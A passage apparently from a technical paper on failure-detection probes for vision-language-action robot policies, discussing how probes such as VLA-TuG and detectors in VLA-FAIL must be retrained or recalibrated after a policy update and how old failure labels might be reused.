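Developers update VLAs often, and further training changes the hidden states that a probe was fitted to. The two π0 models in SimplerEnv share a design but needed separate probes. They are an extreme case, because they were trained on data from different robots. A short round of fine-tuning might leave the hidden states similar enough for the old probe to work.

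None of the studies in the table tests this. A simple experiment would run the old probe unchanged on the updated policy and compare its ROC-AUC with that of a probe trained on new rollouts. Retraining VLA-TuG takes only seconds, but it requires hidden states from the updated policy's rollouts, including failed ones. If the update raises the success rate from 90% to 95%, collecting another 100 failures takes about 2,000 rollouts instead of 1,000.

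A team that has kept its camera images could reuse some of its old failures by passing the recorded images and instructions through the updated VLA and storing the new hidden states. This is easiest for a probe like VLA-TuG, whose input comes from the part of the network that processes images and text. Labels from after a mistake should remain valid, because a dropped pot is a failure regardless of which policy dropped it. Labels from before the mistake are less reliable, since the new policy might have avoided the failure. VLA-TuG trains on those earlier steps, so outdated labels could harm it most.

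Podolinsky and colleagues have released hidden states, labels, prompts and splits. These are useful for comparing probes on the same versions of π0.5 and GR00T, but without the images nobody can recompute the hidden states for a later version.

VLA-FAIL is easier to update. LLMD needs one pass of the new model over its fine-tuning data to recompute the means and covariances, and ACC uses only the actions. Both thresholds would still need fresh calibration rollouts, but no new failures.
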